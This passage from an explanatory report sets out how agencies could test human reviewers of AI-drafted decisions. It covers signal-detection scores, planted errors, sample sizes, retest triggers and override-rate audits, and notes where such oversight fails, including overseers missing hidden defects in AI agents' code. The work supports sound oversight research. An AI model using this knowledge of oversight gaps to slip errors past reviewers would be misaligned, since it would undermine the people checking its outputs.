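The board has since offered an alternative to the ten-year exam. Doctors answer up to 30 questions each quarter, with four minutes for most questions, and may consult references. They learn straight away whether they were right, and the board decides after five years whether they have passed. This meets several of the objections, and frequent feedback may help doctors learn more than one exam a decade. Britain does not require doctors in general to retake an exam. Since 2012 they have had to renew their permission to practise, normally every five years, based on annual appraisals.

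### What predicts who will find a fault

Years of experience are a poor guide to competence. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 studies of doctors' knowledge and quality of care. Just over half found that performance declined on every measure as years in practice increased, and only one found improvement on every measure. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions better than novices did, so experience can help with a particular task, but regulators can't assume that it will.

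The volume of recent work is a better measure and is easy to record. But it is most clearly linked to fewer false alarms, so requiring Nevada's referees to decide 200 appeals a year unaided might stop them from rejecting sound drafts but not help them find more wrong ones. Knowledge exams may identify people who lack the background to recognise an error, but they don't measure whether someone notices it in the hundredth file of the day.

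Direct tests of detection come closest to the skill that the law relies on, but the evidence for them is weaker than their relevance suggests. PERFORMS scores are only a weak guide to how an individual performs at work, and no study described here compares tested readers or screeners with similar people who were never tested. Airport screeners also did worse when an outsider ran the same test, which gives regulators a reason not to rely on an employer's own figures.

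## How a reviewer's competence could be tested

Specialists have refined the tests for mammogram readers and baggage screeners over many years, but an agency like Nevada's would have to build its own. Gan and Gan describe a method that needs only a set of cases with known answers and some simple statistics, though they offer it as a proposal, not a validated standard.

### Building the test

The agency first has to name each kind of error it wants referees to catch. "Wrong rulings" is too broad, because a referee might spot every repealed statute but rarely notice that the tool has overlooked a document. The Dutch data protection authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, gives examples specific enough to test. An algorithm might treat an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when somebody has only misplaced a comma, or draw the wrong conclusion from an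 empty address field when the person's address is protected. For each kind of error, the agency should also decide how quickly a referee must find it and what information she will have.

Next, the agency needs test cases. It can use old appeals, but the original rulings may have been wrong, so two senior referees who won't take the test should decide each appeal separately. If the tool seldom makes the error being tested, the agency can plant it in drafts the referees have already checked. Gan and Gan suggest doing the same for research produced by AI, for example by planting a sign error or an unsuitable statistical test in a verified analysis.

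The test must also include sound drafts. Referees should get their usual files and time. They should write the ruling they would actually issue, since people sometimes recognise an AI error and follow the AI anyway.

Each referee then decides appeals both with and without the AI. Without it, she works from the hearing record alone. With it, she reads the AI's draft first, as she would at work. Because she would remember appeals she had already decided, the agency needs two sets of similar difficulty. Half of the referees decide the first set without the AI and the second with it, and the other half do the reverse. Suppose a referee rules correctly in 85 of 100 appeals by herself, but in only 60 of 100 similar appeals after reading a wrong draft. She knows the law well enough, and the wrong drafts are causing the additional errors.

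The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) suggests a test that takes fewer resources, for routine, non-urgent work. Reviewers would record their own decision before seeing the system's, which would make automation bias easier to detect.

### Scoring detection and false alarms together

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat oversight as a signal detection problem. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. For example, the referee might find each draft suspicious to some degree. Wrong drafts would seem more suspicious on average, but some correct drafts would seem more suspicious than some wrong ones. She would reject a draft when her suspicion passed a certain threshold.

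The sensitivity index, d', measures how well she can tell the two kinds apart. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it as the distance between the averages of the two bell curves, in standard deviations. We can calculate it from her test results:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of wrong drafts she catches. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(5%) is −1.645 and z(90%) is 1.282. A referee who catches 50 percent of wrong drafts and rejects 5 percent of sound ones has a d' of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. To catch 90 percent with the same false-alarm rate, she would need a d' of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93.

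| Reviewer | Errors caught | Sound work rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects almost everything | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Experts who assessed AI reports on teaching videos | 44% | 10% | 1.13 |
| Referee in the worked example | 50% | 5% | 1.645 |
| The same referee, rejecting more readily | 79% | 20% | 1.645 |
| Original Nevada referee | 80% | 5% | 2.49 |
| Referee who meets the 90 percent target | 90% | 5% | 2.926 |

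A reviewer who rejects almost everything catches nearly every error but scores zero, because she rejects sound work just as often. One who approves everything also scores zero. (A rate of exactly 0 or 100 percent has no z-score, so testers usually add half a case to each count. The result is still zero if the test has equal numbers of wrong and sound cases.)

d' would be a poor pass mark by itself, though. A referee with a score of 2.926 who hated rejecting drafts might reject only 0.2 percent of sound ones and catch only half of the wrong ones. She can tell the two apart very well but lets too many errors through. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar point about the design of AI tools, which can shift a person's threshold without changing overall accuracy. A rule should therefore set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate. The agency can then use d' to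 work out whether a referee who fails needs more skill or just needs to reject drafts more readily.

If the agency uses an automated checker, it can also measure how much the checker helps by the increase in the square of the reviewers' d'. In Gan and Gan's middle example, reviewers catch 50 percent of errors without the checker and 91.1 percent with it, at the same false-alarm rate. Their d' rises from 1.645 to 2.993 and its square from 2.71 to 8.96, so the checker adds 6.25. The agency can also score the checker alone on the same cases. If the square of the checker's own d' is well above what it adds, the reviewers may be deferring to it or catching mostly the same errors. Some of the gap could also arise because the checker reports only "pass" or "fail", which gives reviewers less information than a graded score.

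### How many cases are enough

Luck affects any test result. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 wrong cases and 100 sound ones would measure the d' of 1.645 with a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 0.25. The true value could plausibly be between 1.16 and 2.13. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a reviewer in that range would catch between 32 and 69 percent of errors.

This is precise enough to detect a large shortfall. The 90 percent target is about five standard errors above this referee's score, so bad luck can't plausibly explain the gap.

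A small yearly decline is much harder to detect. Suppose the referee loses 15 percent of her trained skill in a year, the rate in Gan and Gan's illustration. She would catch 45 percent of errors instead of 50, and her d' would fall by 0.12. On a new test of the same size, she would have more than a one-in-three chance of scoring higher than the year before. Even after five such years, when she would catch 31 percent of errors, comparing her scores from before and after would probably not show a clear decline.

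Adding sound cases would help, since most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of false alarms. With 400 sound cases instead of 100, the standard error falls to 0.16. Sound cases also take less work to prepare, because nobody has to plant anything in them.

When testing individuals, the practical problem is how to handle referees whose ability is close to the pass mark. Suppose a referee must catch 70 of 100 wrong drafts. A referee who catches 75 percent in the long run would fail about 10 percent of the time, and one who catches 65 percent would pass about 17 percent of the time. Letting everyone who fails retake the test once would nearly eliminate the unfair failures, but the weaker referee would then pass about 31 percent of the time. It would be better to use 200 wrong drafts and require referees to catch 140. The stronger referee would then fail about 4 percent of the time,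 and the weaker one would pass about 8 percent of the time.

Teams are easier to judge than individuals because chance errors partly cancel out in an average. If all referees declined at the same rate, an agency would need about 70 of them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the one-year decline with the smaller test, or a little over 30 if each judged 400 sound cases. It would also have to prevent an easier set of cases from hiding the decline, for example by giving half the team set A in the first year and set B in the second, and the other half the reverse. An agency could therefore use individual scores to find people far below the standard, and team averages to decide how often everyone should retest.

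### What should trigger a retest

Testing referees on a fixed date is the simplest approach, and an inspector can easily check whether the agency has done it. But a referee who has decided almost no appeals herself for six months, or who has just returned from a long absence, may need a test sooner.

A change in the AI system can also make an old result irrelevant. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring again, after every retraining or change of model or supplier, how far the AI and its checkers fail on the same cases. If Nevada's tool changed every month, a full test each time would take too many working days. The agency could first run the new version on a set of old appeals, and referees would only need to judge the drafts. If the tool made the same kinds of mistakes as before, the old scores would still be informative. If it made new kinds, referees could take a short test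 on those.

The fourth trigger is an override rate far below the tool's known error rate. Suppose an audit shows that the tool gets about 100 of every 1,000 drafts wrong, and a referee has changed only 20 of her last 1,000. Even if all 20 changes were correct, she caught only about 20 percent of the errors. The UK Information Commissioner's Office recommends in *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, that organisations log each override and the reason for it, so many employers should already have the figures.

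The log is much less informative without the system's error rate. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor. The officers corrected at most a quarter of VioGén's mistakes if it was wrong in 20 percent of cases, but they may have corrected all of them if it was wrong in 5 percent. A high override rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is competent either, because she may be overriding correct recommendations.

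### A supervised return

A referee who fails the test badly should stop signing rulings alone, but she could go on deciding appeals while a qualified colleague checks each ruling before it goes out. In at least some cases the colleague should reach a decision before reading hers, or the colleague may start approving her rulings without properly checking them. She would return to working alone after passing a test with new cases.

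What she practises in the meantime should depend on where she went wrong. The agency can work this out by comparing her results on the two parts of the test with her record of catching errors planted in her ordinary work.

| Decides well without a draft | Catches wrong drafts in the test | Catches planted errors at work | What she probably needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Practice at deciding appeals herself |
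| Yes | No | No | Practice at reaching her own view before reading the draft |
| Yes | Yes | No | More time, fuller files or help with staying attentive |

In the last case the agency may be at fault. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the information be available and that the reviewer notice it and interpret it correctly. In a formal test she gets the whole file, so the test can't show that the file she gets at work is usually incomplete.

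### Why a good score might mislead

People may try harder when they know they are being tested, as the gap between airport screeners' results in annual reviews and in covert tests suggests. Unannounced planted errors reduce this problem, provided that the software withdraws the faulty draft before it can affect a claimant. The ICO, the British regulator, lists a similar method called "mystery shopping" among its options for employers, in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

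Reviewers also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes this loss of vigilance as well documented, though it gives no figures. A test in which half of the drafts are wrong may therefore overstate how well a reviewer will perform at work if only one draft in 100 there is wrong.

Making the test realistic in this respect makes it less precise. Suppose 40 referees share 60,000 drafts a year from a tool that is wrong 1 percent of the time, and the agency plants errors in another 2 percent. This triples the error rate, yet each referee sees only 30 planted errors a year. If the team catches 75 percent of them, the agency can estimate the team's catch rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, but each referee's only to within about 15. Planting errors in daily work is therefore a good way to judge the team, but judging individual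 referees still requires a formal test.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes checking this for software by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by her miss rate on independently planted errors. If a referee misses 20 percent of planted errors but 40 percent of the tool's own, the ratio is 2, and she misses the tool's errors twice as often as her test score suggests. But the agency can include only real errors that somebody has found, and the subtlest ones may remain undetected in closed files, so the ratio could understate the problem.

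Research offers little help in testing reviewers' competence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI in their jobs.

The most serious difficulty is that some AI outputs may be too hard for any available reviewer to assess. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They felt confident but missed defects that gave no outward sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. A test could at least measure this failure if its designers knew about the defects, as the experimenters did. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors, so a test for people who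 oversee agents should also let them follow and interrupt the agent's work.

No test can measure how well reviewers detect errors where nobody knows the right answer. The Dutch authority imagines a recruiter who doubts an applicant's leadership after interviewing her, while an algorithm has given her a 9 for leadership based on her cover letter. There may be no fact that settles which assessment is right. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises a related problem about fairness. If the company that supplies a hiring tool defines fairness as a minimum selection rate for minority groups, it is unclear whether the employer's reviewer has to accept that definition. Without an agreed standard, it is hard to prove that the AI biased the reviewer's decision.

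An agency could report how much of the work its test covers. If senior referees agreed on the right ruling in only 80 of 100 old appeals, a high score on those 80 would be little evidence of how well a reviewer would handle the other 20. Where experts disagree on most cases, the agency has no good evidence that review catches errors and should rely on other safeguards.

### Checklists and empirical tests

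A regulator also needs a way to check that employers' reviewers are competent. In the position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, Langer, Lazar and Baum expect methods to fall somewhere between simple checklists and experiments that measure reviewers' performance.

Checklists are cheap, and an ordinary auditor can use them. For example, the ICO's audit guidance says reviewers should have suitable qualifications, training, independence and a manageable caseload. It also calls for a test plan with target accuracy rates, but these are for the AI system, not its reviewers.

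Langer and his co-authors doubt that anyone could write a complete checklist, because the requirements could always be made more detailed. They warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement might count as compliant, and an employer could justify its choices after the fact as the best available.

Experiments provide much better evidence but require people who know how to design them and interpret the results. A finding about one workplace may not apply to another, and it is unclear how often to repeat an experiment as software and staff change. Small firms would struggle most to meet these demands.

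The paper suggests starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results are unclear. That would save money, but it would miss employers with clear paperwork and poor reviewers. Cigna's doctors, for example, would have met any requirement for medical qualifications. A better arrangement would use the checklist to find obvious failures, such as reviewers with no time to open the files, and then test a random sample of the employers that pass.

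Such a test could be fairly small, because the regulator would be looking for gross failures, not ranking individuals. Suppose the regulator gives a team 30 wrong drafts and requires it to catch at least 15. A team that catches 70 percent of errors on average would fail less than 1 percent of the time, and one that catches 30 percent would pass about 2 percent of the time. The regulator would need to mix in a similar number of sound drafts so that a team couldn't pass by rejecting everything.
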